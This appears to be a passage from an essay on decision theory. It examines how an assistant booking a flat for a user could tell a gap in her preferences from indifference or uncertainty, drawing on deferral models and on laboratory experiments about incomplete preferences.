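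Every hidden comparison in this benchmark has an answer, because the possible preferences are all complete rankings. Good scores on these tasks therefore do not show that a model can recognize a gap. If Ana were in case two and the assistant had to book A or B, it would follow the rule and ask her for the missing comparison, but she would have none to give.

### The same numbers across a gap

Suppose Ana is in case two and draws a new weight between 0.3 and 0.7 each time she chooses. The assistant wrongly assumes that she has one fixed w. Before its first question, it calculates that her answer is worth 0.6. After she picks A, it calculates that asking the same question again is worth zero. Both values are the same as in case one, because the calculation uses only the assistant's assumptions and the answers so far, which are the same in both cases.

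Asking again would show the difference. In case one, Ana picks A again if she makes no mistakes. In case two, she picks B half the time, which the assistant considered impossible. If we start with the two cases equally likely and she picks A five more times in a row, the probability of case two falls to 1/33, or about 3%. A single B would rule out the mistake-free version of case one, but not a fixed w with mistakes or a taste that drifts. A person with a gap might also repeat her first choice to be consistent.

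The assistant will never run this test if it follows its own calculation, because it values the repeat at zero and any question takes some time or effort. Even an assistant that took case two seriously might not find the test worthwhile for a single booking. It infers a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and books a flat that is best at that weight. In case two, Ana prefers one flat to another only if she ranks it higher at every weight in her range, so she does not prefer any other available flat to the one booked. Mistaking her gap for a preference therefore does no harm in one booking. It can do harm later, for instance if she asks for B and the assistant is so sure she prefers A that it treats her request as a mistake.

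### Why several utilities give no single value

Suppose the assistant knows that Ana is in case two and knows her range. It could still ask her to choose and then book the flat she picks. Since she picks each flat half the time, asking her is equivalent to tossing a coin.

| w | Book A | Book B | Ask and follow her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

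Asking gains 1.2 over booking A at w = 0.3 and loses 1.2 at w = 0.7. Compared with booking B, the gain and loss are reversed. The formula for the value of information subtracts the utility of the best current decision. No decision here is best at every weight, so there is no single number to subtract.

If we apply the formula to one weight at a time, the result is zero at every weight, because the assistant already knows how each weight ranks the flats and Ana's answer cannot change that. In this sense, asking about a known gap has zero value. Averaging over the weights would give a single number, but it would require probabilities that her multi-utility set does not contain.

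An assistant that doesn't know her range may still have something to learn. She prefers A to the flat with scores (7, 2.5) if her range starts at 0.35, but has a gap if it starts at 0.3. Booking A is acceptable in both cases, so the assistant doesn't need to ask, even though it doesn't know whether there is a gap. If one possible range made her prefer A and another made her prefer the other flat, it would need to ask.

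### When to leave the decision to Ana

Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that has an alternative to the current plan. It can act on the alternative at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts or rejects it. Suppose Ana has a booking for B and the alternative is A. The table gives the expected utility of deferring in case one and of the better of the assistant's other two options. Where Ana can make mistakes, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

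| What the assistant knows | Without deferring | Defer, Ana is reliable | Defer, Ana makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is 0.62 | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| w is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.38 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove when an assistant should defer to a person with a single utility function. An uncertain assistant should always defer to a reliable person. An assistant that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by deferring to a reliable person and should never defer to one who makes mistakes. If the assistant is uncertain and the person makes mistakes, whether to defer depends on the degree of each. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred.

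The gains from deferring in the second row of the table, 0.6 and 0.38, are the same as the value of Ana's first answer. But an assistant that defers has to accept Ana's decision, whereas it could ignore her answer to a question. Deferring can therefore have negative value, as it does when the assistant knows that w is 0.62 and Ana makes mistakes.

An assistant has less reason to defer when asking has a downside. If Ana loses anything by replying, an assistant that is certain of her utility will never defer, even if she is perfectly reliable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep a supervisory role should not penalize the assistant for sending messages.

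Forcing a person to choose across a gap in their preferences can have the same effect, because it makes a rational person look unreliable. An assistant that is certain of a w it inferred from such choices will not defer to Ana, even though she has no single w.

For a reliable person who can leave options unranked, Benavoli and colleagues prove only that neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring on all of her utility functions. In their model, a person who finds the options incomparable keeps the current plan. Deferring to Ana in case two would therefore leave her with B, while acting would give her A, and neither flat is better at every weight. The theorem gives no reason here to reject deferring, acting or doing nothing. In case one, by contrast, an assistant that did not know w would gain 0.6 by deferring to a reliable Ana. Ana may still want to make an arbitrary choice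 herself, but that reason to defer is unrelated to information.

### Postponing a decision when there is nothing to learn

Ana can also gain by waiting for information. Suppose she has a single w but doesn't know it, and considers every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. If she would learn w by staying a week in each flat, postponing the decision until then is worth 0.6 to her, by the same calculation as before. If she already knows w, postponing is worth nothing. If she has a gap in her tastes and knows that it will last, the stay would not give her a preference between A and B, so it has no value as information. Her willingness to pay for a trial stay is therefore evidence that she expects to discover a preference.

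*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) bases its theory on this difference. People who expect to resolve their uncertainty have a reason to keep their options open, but those who expect the incomparability to last do not, and may even dislike having both options. In the theory, Ana would rather have either A or B as her only option than be able to choose between them.

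This pattern helps separate a gap from some other reasons for wanting fewer options. If B were merely tempting, Ana might pay to remove it from the list, but she would not also pay to remove A. Arlegi and colleagues contrast their theory with models of temptation and regret for this reason. They also allow for people who mind a gap only when it affects options they might choose. A vegetarian who cannot rank chicken and turkey may not mind a menu with both, as long as it also has one vegetarian meal.

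Other theories predict that people with gaps will keep their options open. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies an agent that avoids committing whenever it is in doubt. Under assumptions common in this literature, if such an agent is even slightly indecisive about some options, it must prefer flexibility everywhere. A person with a gap might therefore pay to postpone a choice or pay to avoid having a choice, depending on how she deals with doubt, so her refusal to wait is not evidence that she has a preference.

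Postponing a choice is more revealing when waiting cannot provide information. Suppose Ana pays to hold both flats for a week, knowing she will not visit them or hear anything new. The value of information cannot explain this. A gap combined with a cautious rule could, but so could a dislike of making decisions. She might also hope to work out her own w by thinking, in which case waiting does provide information. Experiments on deferral therefore need to control what people can learn by waiting and check what they expect to learn.

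### What a zero needs before it supports a gap

The assistant that wrongly assumed a fixed w calculated the same zero in both cases, so the zero did not make a gap in preference more likely. To find evidence for a gap, the assistant has to rule out the other explanations.

| Other explanation for the zero | What to check | New evidence from Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining ambiguity does not affect this booking | whether it would affect a choice between other flats | no |
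| The available questions cannot reveal w | whether knowing w would be worth something | no |
| The calculation looks only one question ahead | whether several answers together would be worth something | no |
| Ana can correct the booking later | whether asking would be worth something if the booking were final | no |
| Ana has already reported a settled preference | whether she gives the same answer again | yes |
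| Ana is indifferent | whether a slight improvement to one flat gives her a preference | yes |
| Ana does not yet know what she prefers | whether more facts or a trial stay would settle it | yes |

The calculations can account for a zero without a gap in Ana's preferences, but they cannot show that she has a gap, because they consider only complete rankings. The evidence for a gap has to come from her. A gap becomes a serious possibility if she switches between A and B when asked again, still switches between A+ and B, always takes A+ over A, and remains undecided after living in both flats.

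All of those observations would also fit if her taste were changing over time. So the assistant would also need to let her say, when she chooses, that she cannot compare the two flats, and then find out why.

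## Experiments that look for gaps in people's preferences

Economists have tried several of these checks in the laboratory, mostly with bets and small consumer goods. Nobody can observe a gap directly, so the experiments let people do something other than pick an option, such as postpone the choice, leave it to chance or decline to rank. But people may do these things for reasons other than a gap in their preferences.

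### What choices would reveal a gap

Choice theorists have worked out how a gap would show up in choices alone. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) model a person with gaps as willing to choose any option that no available alternative beats. If the assistant offers Ana flats A and B and lets her pick more than one, she picks both in case two. When it adds A+, she drops A, because A+ beats it, but keeps B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would also pick both at first, but she would pick only A+ once it was added, as in the sweetening test.

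Michael Mandler studies sequences of trades. Suppose Ana gives up a flat only for one she prefers. If she holds A, she refuses B but accepts A+, which is slightly better than A. If she holds B, she refuses A+. Her choices of A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A form a cycle, which would usually count as irrational. But she never makes a trade that leaves her worse off, and she cannot go from A+ to B and then to A, the sequence that Broome objected to. Her refusal to swap A for B, or B even for A+, rules out indifference. It could still mean that she gets attached to whichever flat she holds, which can also happen to people with complete preferences.

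Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) ask when random choices could come from indifference, from indecisiveness or from experimentation, in which a person sometimes tries something other than the best option. In case two, Ana sometimes takes A over B and sometimes takes B over A+, which indifference cannot explain. An experimenter might also take A over A+, but Ana never does. This approach works only for people who choose randomly when they have a gap in preference. It would not work if Ana always took the quieter flat when she had no preference, because her choices would not be random.

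### Choosing more than one option

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. There were six options, each a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total, and every menu contained two, three or four of these options. At the end, the computer selected one menu at random. People who had picked only some of its options then chose one option from the menu, and they lost money if they had not picked it before. People who had picked all of its options received one of them at random.

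Gerasimou aimed to measure indifference. For 100 of the 138 people (72%), removing at most 15 of the 50 choices made the rest fit a complete ranking, possibly with ties. This is a generous standard, though none of 10,000 simulated random choosers met it. Of those 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their ranking.

The payment rule gave people another reason to pick several options. Someone who picked two options out of three could choose between them later for free, whereas someone who picked both options out of two left the decision to chance. People picked both options in 16% of the two-option menus, but at least two in 54% of the three-option menus.

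Neither ties nor gaps can fully explain this difference. If a person picks both A and B from a menu of three because no option there beats either of them, then neither beats the other, and the person should also pick both when only A and B are on offer. Each pair appears in four of the 20 three-option menus, so picking both options in 16% of the 15 pairs could account for several picks in at most 49% of the three-option menus, and only if no third option beat either member of those pairs. Some people probably picked several options just to avoid ruling any out.

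Bouacida explores whether forcing people to choose a single option explains some of the inconsistency in experiments, and used a different payment rule. As Gerasimou describes it, people received one of their picks at random and a small bonus for each extra pick. Under this rule, people can't pick several options in order to choose among them later, but they may add a slightly worse option to earn the bonus.

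### Paying to postpone

One way to test for gaps in people's preferences is to let them postpone a choice. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) assumes that a person is indecisive between two options exactly when she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either option now. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) uses this assumption to test for gaps in an experiment with two sessions a week apart. In the first session, participants could commit to a sure amount, commit to a lottery with two equally likely prizes, or keep both options for the second session. They received a small bonus for committing early.

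Suppose the options are €10 for sure and an even chance of €4 or €20, and the bonus is 20 cents. A person counts as having a gap if she turns down both €10.20 for sure and an even chance of €4.20 or €20.20 so that she can still choose between the original two options. An indifferent person would take the bonus.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. In an earlier version of the study, *Are preferences incomplete?*, two-thirds of the people whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. Incompleteness averaged about 17% on the study's measure and did not depend significantly on how risky the lottery was.

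The bonus rules out indifference, but people with no gap may also pay to wait, for example if they expect to feel differently about risk next week. Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, found that 48% of people strictly preferred flexibility when choosing between menus of work contracts. A model in which people are uncertain about their future preferences described their choices well. The test can also miss gaps, because people who dislike choosing may commit early to avoid it, as in the theory of Arlegi and colleagues.

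### Leaving the choice to chance

Experiments that let people randomize avoid the problem of waiting because they take place in one session. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked people to make 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. One urn had an unknown mix that stayed the same throughout. The other had a known mix, which went from all red to all black in steps of five percentage points. Drawing a ball of the person's chosen colour paid €15. In every decision, people could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device would then pick the urn.

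Someone with a single estimate of her chance of winning with the unknown urn should be indifferent between the urns at most once. If her estimate is 42%, she prefers the known urn when it gives a 45% chance and the unknown urn when the known one gives 40%. But if she can say only that the chance is between 33% and 47%, she cannot rank the urns when the known one gives 35%, 40% or 45%, so she may use the random device three times.

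Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% used it at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl had left out another 20 who made a clearly inferior choice in the first or last decision, but including them gave similar results. The samples were small, but the follow-up experiments tested the main alternatives:

- When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10% of 40 people used the random device more than once. This counts against carelessness. It also counts against a general dislike of choosing, since people could avoid the choice just as easily as before.
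- When the prize for the unknown urn rose to €20, people still used the random device repeatedly, but mostly when the known urn offered a higher chance of winning than before. A range of estimates predicts this shift.

People's uncertainty about their own tastes is also an unlikely explanation, because both urns paid money and presumably everyone preferred more money to less.

Hedging is harder to exclude. A person with a complete ranking may dislike relying on an unknown chance and prefer a mixture of the two urns to either one alone. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) therefore reports a further experiment in which people who kept randomizing could pay a small amount to do so. A hedger should be willing to pay for the mixture, while a person with a gap has no preference for it and may use it only when it is free. The choices of about half of the repeated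 randomizers fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a preference for randomizing, and the rest fitted both. Since only about half of all participants randomized repeatedly, incomplete preferences are the better explanation for about a quarter of all participants.

Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, interpret payment in the opposite way. In their experiment, 100 people played a game in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing, so a low offer makes that player choose between money and fairness. Players could choose a probability of accepting instead of a definite answer, and then say how much they would pay to use it. Over 90% randomized at least once. They took longer over these decisions and were willing to pay to randomize, and to pay most for probabilities near 50%.

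Qiu and Ong conclude that these people were indecisive. Their willingness to pay rules out indifference, but a receiver with a complete ranking might think that a 40% chance of rejection is the right response to a slightly unfair offer, and would pay for that too. Whether payment counts for or against a gap depends on how people deal with gaps. People who randomize only because they have no better way to choose should not pay, while cautious people who see the mixture as a compromise between their conflicting motives should.

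### Bounds that every complete preference must respect

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out which answers someone with complete preferences could give, even if that person likes to hedge, and look for answers outside those limits. This method doesn't require them to assume how people deal with gaps in their preferences.

In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each bet, they stated the known chance of winning that they considered equally good. They could also give a range, such as 45% to 55%. For any known chance inside the range, a coin toss would decide whether they got the bet or the known chance. They then chose between the two bets directly, or divided a single bet between the shapes by setting the probability of each.

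Suppose someone gives the range 45% to 55% for both shapes. The argument that her preferences are incomplete has four steps:

1. When the known chance is 55%, she takes a coin toss between it and a bet on the left shape, although she could have had the known chance itself. If her preferences are complete, she must find the coin toss at least as good as a 55% chance. The same is true for the right shape.
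2. If she likes hedging, or at least does not mind it, an equal mixture of these two coin tosses must also be at least as good as a 55% chance.
3. Exactly one shape is larger, so betting on each with probability one half wins half the time. The mixture therefore wins with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.
4. She would have to find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, but everyone prefers the higher chance.

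A person with a gap avoids the contradiction at the first step, because she may take the coin toss without finding it at least as good. If u_L and u_R are the upper ends of the two ranges, the general condition for complete preferences is

½ × ((u_L + u_R)/2 + ½) ≥ the smaller of u_L and u_R

Some gaps satisfy this condition. If a person thinks the right shape has a 40% to 80% chance of being larger, she will give that range for the right shape and 20% to 60% for the left. Both sides of the inequality are then 0.6, so the test does not detect her gap.

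Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers did not fit any complete preference that allows hedging and satisfies a mild form of transitivity. Nearly three-quarters of the students gave such answers at least once, although the shapes were hidden in one of the 12 rounds and the larger shape was easy to spot in two others. The figures were similar for students who did well on a quiz about the rules.

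Some of these violations are better evidence of a gap than others. Only 18% of the rounds with a range broke the condition above. The other violations were conflicts between the range and the direct choice between the bets. For example, complete preferences do not allow someone to put everything on the right shape after giving a range for it that starts below 50%. But neither does the model of gaps that Halevy and colleagues compare with their data, in which people mix the bets whenever they cannot rank them. Someone might answer this way because they dealt with a gap by picking one bet outright, or because they were not paying attention.

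Two of the rounds are hard to explain by noise alone. One showed two squares, and the other showed two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. A larger square has longer sides, but comparing rectangles means weighing height against width. People identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, half of the people gave exactly 50% for both bets, as an indifferent person would. Only 18% did so for the rectangles, and more people gave ranges. The share of answers that no complete preference of this kind could fit rose from 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles.

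These are gaps in belief, however, and anyone with a ruler could close them, so the experiment is not evidence of gaps in taste.

### Letting people say that they do not know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people directly whether they could rank pairs of gambles. The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, the 639 main participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm would learn from each person's rankings, ignoring the pairs they said they could not rank, and choose a gamble for them in a question they never saw.

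39% of people said at least once that they did not know. They did so rarely, in about 3 of 50 comparisons on average and never in more than 17. They seemed to distinguish this answer from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. The gambles that people could not rank were also less alike than those they ranked the same.

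This experiment also gives evidence about where gaps come from. About half of the participants were unsure how likely the word of the day was to be a verb, and 43% of them reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Among new participants who were told the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. So not knowing the probability explains few of the gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of them to unsettled tastes, which here means unsettled attitudes to risk.

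People who say "I don't know" may still have a ranking, since they could have a definite attitude to risk and be unable to work out what it implies. In an additional treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments behind symbols and formulas, and the share of people who said at least once that they did not know rose to 76%. They take this as a sign that people are willing to use the answer. The increase also shows how readily people give that answer when they lack information. In one pair, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, the first paid 2 + 2x − y dollars more than the second, where x and y were hidden amounts. Anyone who knew x and y could have ranked these gambles at once, yet 51% said they did not know how to.

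The same participants also made every comparison in a forced version, without the options "the same" and "I don't know". When they had given a strict ranking in the free version, they chose the opposite gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people are unaware of. On this view, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

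We can learn very little from that figure, because ordinary mistakes would produce almost the same one. A typical participant gave about 45 strict rankings. Someone with complete preferences who made a mistake in 7% of repetitions, half the observed rate, would have a 96% chance of reversing at least one of them. Participants did make mistakes. When one gamble paid more whatever the word was, they ranked it higher only 89% of the time. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) also note that many experiments have found people choosing differently when they face the same risky choice again.

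The pattern of reversals across comparisons is better evidence. More people reversed their choice on the comparisons where more people said they did not know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment. Mistakes spread evenly over the questions would not produce this pattern. Some comparisons are evidently harder than others, but a hard comparison may still have an answer, as with Tversky and Russo's rectangles.

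### Does forcing a choice make people less consistent?

If people have gaps, forcing them to choose should make their choices less consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* with 282 people and 26 menus of two to five headsets. They required 128 people to pick a headset from every menu and let the other 154 answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, people made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners paid a small fee if they had deferred at that menu and a larger fee if they had originally picked a different headset.

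Costa-Gomes and colleagues counted a person as consistent unless they picked one headset over another in one menu and did the reverse in a different menu. The table compares their results with those of Nielsen and Rigotti.

| Measure | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Headsets: people who were fully consistent | 57% | 71% |
| The same, minus the share expected from random choice | 57% | 61% |
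| Headsets: consistent people among the most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |
| Headsets: consistent people among the least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Gambles: answers that violated transitivity | 4.0% | 3.3% |

Forcing a choice was associated with more inconsistency in both experiments. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Correcting for this reduces the advantage of free choice for headsets from 14 percentage points to 4. In a third experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, with pairs of lotteries, the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

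The effect was clearest among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. They were much less consistent when they had to choose than when they could skip a menu, while decisive people were about equally consistent either way. We would expect this if forced choices across gaps caused the inconsistency. But indecisive people may also have skipped the menus where they would have made mistakes, and those menus could be difficult for reasons other than a gap.

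The deferrals have several possible explanations. About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. For 81% of these people, a model with incomplete preferences described the deferrals and choices better than a complete ranking did. In that model, a person picks a headset only if she prefers it to every other one in the menu, and otherwise defers. One participant, for example, picked headset v from one menu and headset z from another, but deferred whenever both were available. However, the comparison is biased toward the model with incomplete preferences, because under a complete ranking every deferral counts as a mistake.

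In the first round of the experiment, people could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. In the second round they could not try them out, and they deferred about as often. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues had also lowered the fee for deferring from £1 to 50p and raised the fee for changing one's mind from £4 to £6. With those fees, a person who saw more than a 1 in 12 chance of coming to prefer another headset by at least £6 would be better off deferring, even if she had a complete ranking all along.

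In the first round, some menus offered only one headset, and 58 people in the free-choice group deferred at one or more of these. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people, which left 86 in the group, but report that the main results hold with them included. A gap in preference cannot explain why someone would pay to put off a choice from one option, but a dislike of choosing or a misunderstanding of the rules might.

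Among people who had to choose, the odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. The free-choice group showed no clear improvement. The people who had to choose may have been discovering preferences they already had, or forming new ones.

### Which tests a learner could run

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment would be the easiest for Ana's assistant to copy, by letting her say that she does not know. Their payment rule matches the assistant's situation exactly, because the assistant also learns from her answers and then chooses for her. She therefore has a reason to rank the flats truthfully, and to say "I don't know" when she would not want the assistant to rely on her answer. The assistant can then check for missing facts and try a slightly improved flat, as before.

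The assistant could also ask Ana for a shortlist instead of a single choice, and add A+ to see whether she drops A but keeps B. It should avoid the incentive in Gerasimou's design. If Ana expects to make the final choice herself, she may list a flat just to keep it available. If the assistant will pick from the list at random, she has a reason to leave out any flat she likes less than another on the list.

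Tests that involve postponing or randomizing need more care. If both landlords agree to hold their flats, the assistant could offer Ana a small discount for deciding today, but to interpret her choice it would have to know what she expects to learn by waiting. It could also offer to toss a coin for her. If she were willing to pay for the toss, that would rule out indifference but would not show whether she has a gap.

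The bounds of Halevy and colleagues would help the assistant learn about Ana's beliefs but not her tastes. The argument works because betting equally on an event and its opposite gives a known chance of winning. The assistant could offer her bets for and against a bar opening in the empty shop to check whether she has a settled view of how likely that is. It could not do the same for flats A and B, because a coin toss between them isn't equivalent to any known chance of a prize.

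An assistant with a single principal also has much less data than these experiments. Comparing forced with free choice and linking reported gaps to reversals both depend on many people answering the same questions. A company with many users could run such comparisons, but they would show which questions are hard for people in general, not whether Ana has a gap. With Ana alone, the assistant would have to repeat questions, and she may remember her earlier answers. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are and discuss how to elicit them, which could help an assistant estimate the size of a gap, not only detect it.

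| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Could an assistant run it on Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks several flats, then an improved one joins the list | indifference | a wish to keep options open, careless picks, changing taste | yes |
| She may swap the flat she holds for a slightly better alternative | indifference | attachment to what she has | yes, if bookings are easy to change |
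| She can postpone, but committing now earns a bonus | indifference | uncertainty about her future taste, waiting for information | yes, if the flats stay available |
| She can leave a series of choices to chance for free | indifference, if she does so repeatedly; carelessness and dislike of choosing, with a control task | hedging, a liking for randomness | partly, with small stakes |
| She can pay to leave a choice to chance | indifference | whether payment is a sign of hedging or of a gap | partly, with small stakes |
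| She gives ranges for two opposite bets | indifference, hedging with complete preferences | inattention, ignorance of facts | only for her beliefs |
| She can say that she does not know how she ranks two flats | indifference, if she understands the answers | ignorance of facts or of her own taste, gaps she is unaware of | yes |
| She makes the same choices with and without the option to decline | equal consistency in both conditions | ordinary mistakes on hard questions, preferences that form as she chooses | only roughly, since she may remember her answers |
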